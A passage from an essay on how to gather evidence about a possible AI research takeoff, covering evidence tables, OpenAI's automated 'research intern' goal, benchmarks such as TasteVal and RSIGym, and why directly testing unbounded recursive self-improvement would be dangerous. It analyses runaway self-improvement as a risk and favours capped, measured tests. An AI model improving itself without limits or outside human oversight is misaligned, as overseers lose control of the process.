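| Universities or Chinese companies with few chips keep making large algorithmic advances | strong | leading companies had already made the same discoveries in secret |
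| Companies with less compute than their rivals keep up through talent | medium | the rivals use their chips badly |
| AI makes programmers much more productive | weak | coding isn't what limits research |

Committing to such a list makes it harder to treat a weak observation as strong evidence after it occurs. If continued advances from universities would raise someone's estimate of a takeoff, a long period without any has to lower it. The post includes less about what would lower the estimate, and it doesn't define a "large" contribution or set many deadlines, so its author could still reinterpret the results. A stricter list would give each observation a number, a date and a probability under each hypothesis.

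Someone independent should also check the result. In autumn 2025 OpenAI announced that it aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and it says that it met the goal by its own measurements. It deserves credit for setting the date in advance, but it also judged the outcome. Meeting the goal is also little evidence of whether the acceleration will last, because a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction is about equally likely whether the acceleration lasts or fades.

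One commenter on the post doubts that any of this would help. On this view, a takeoff depends on something that AI can scale up and people can't, such as the ability to learn from far fewer experiments. We would then learn as little from watching human research as we would have learned from watching the years before 2020 about how fast COVID-19 would spread. And when an AI system fails to start a takeoff, we learn only that its own level of ability isn't enough. The post's author replies that early AI systems that do research will probably work much like a large human workforce, so weak returns now would make a takeoff less likely to start. That seems right for the first stage, but it doesn't rule out a takeoff started by a later system that works very differently.

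### How far the tests can go

A reader of Ho and Whitfill's essay suggested studying the research tasks that AI would have to take over and finding out what stops it. AI may, for instance, need too many examples, cope badly with unfamiliar problems or fail to learn on the job. The reader thought that measuring progress on these barriers would reveal more than experiments on compute and data.

*TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts at choosing which experiments to run. Each run has 40 hours on one H100 chip, and a separate agent writes the code, so programming skill should affect the result less. If AI systems closed the gap with the experts over a few generations, one common reason for expecting a bottleneck would disappear. In Tadepalli's model, how fast AI takes over the remaining tasks is half of what determines the outcome. Chan and colleagues say there is no data on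 which tasks will stay hard or how much they would hold research back.

So the reader has a point, and these studies are also fairly cheap. But even if every barrier fell and companies had a huge supply of excellent AI researchers, nobody would know whether they could make faster and faster progress on the same chips. Only the experiments on compute and scale address that question.

The companies best able to run those experiments have reasons to keep the results to themselves. Publishing a reliable way to predict the results of large runs from small ones would show outsiders whether compute is a bottleneck, but it would also help every competitor do research faster. Anthropic gave a similar reason for removing much of the evidence from METR's assessment. A company could let an auditor see the details and publish only how often its predictions were right, which would reveal much less.

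The most direct test would be dangerous. It would let AI improve AI without limits to see whether progress keeps accelerating, and if progress did, the test would have started the process it was meant to predict. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, which is trying to automate AI research, admits it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

Researchers can instead measure each link of the loop separately and multiply the results. They can also run the whole loop on small models with a hard spending limit, like the one in RSIGym. But each new AI may be better at research in ways the last one wasn't. If the product were 0.8 with this year's model, the loop would be too weak to sustain itself for now, and the company would have to measure the links again before giving the next model the same job.
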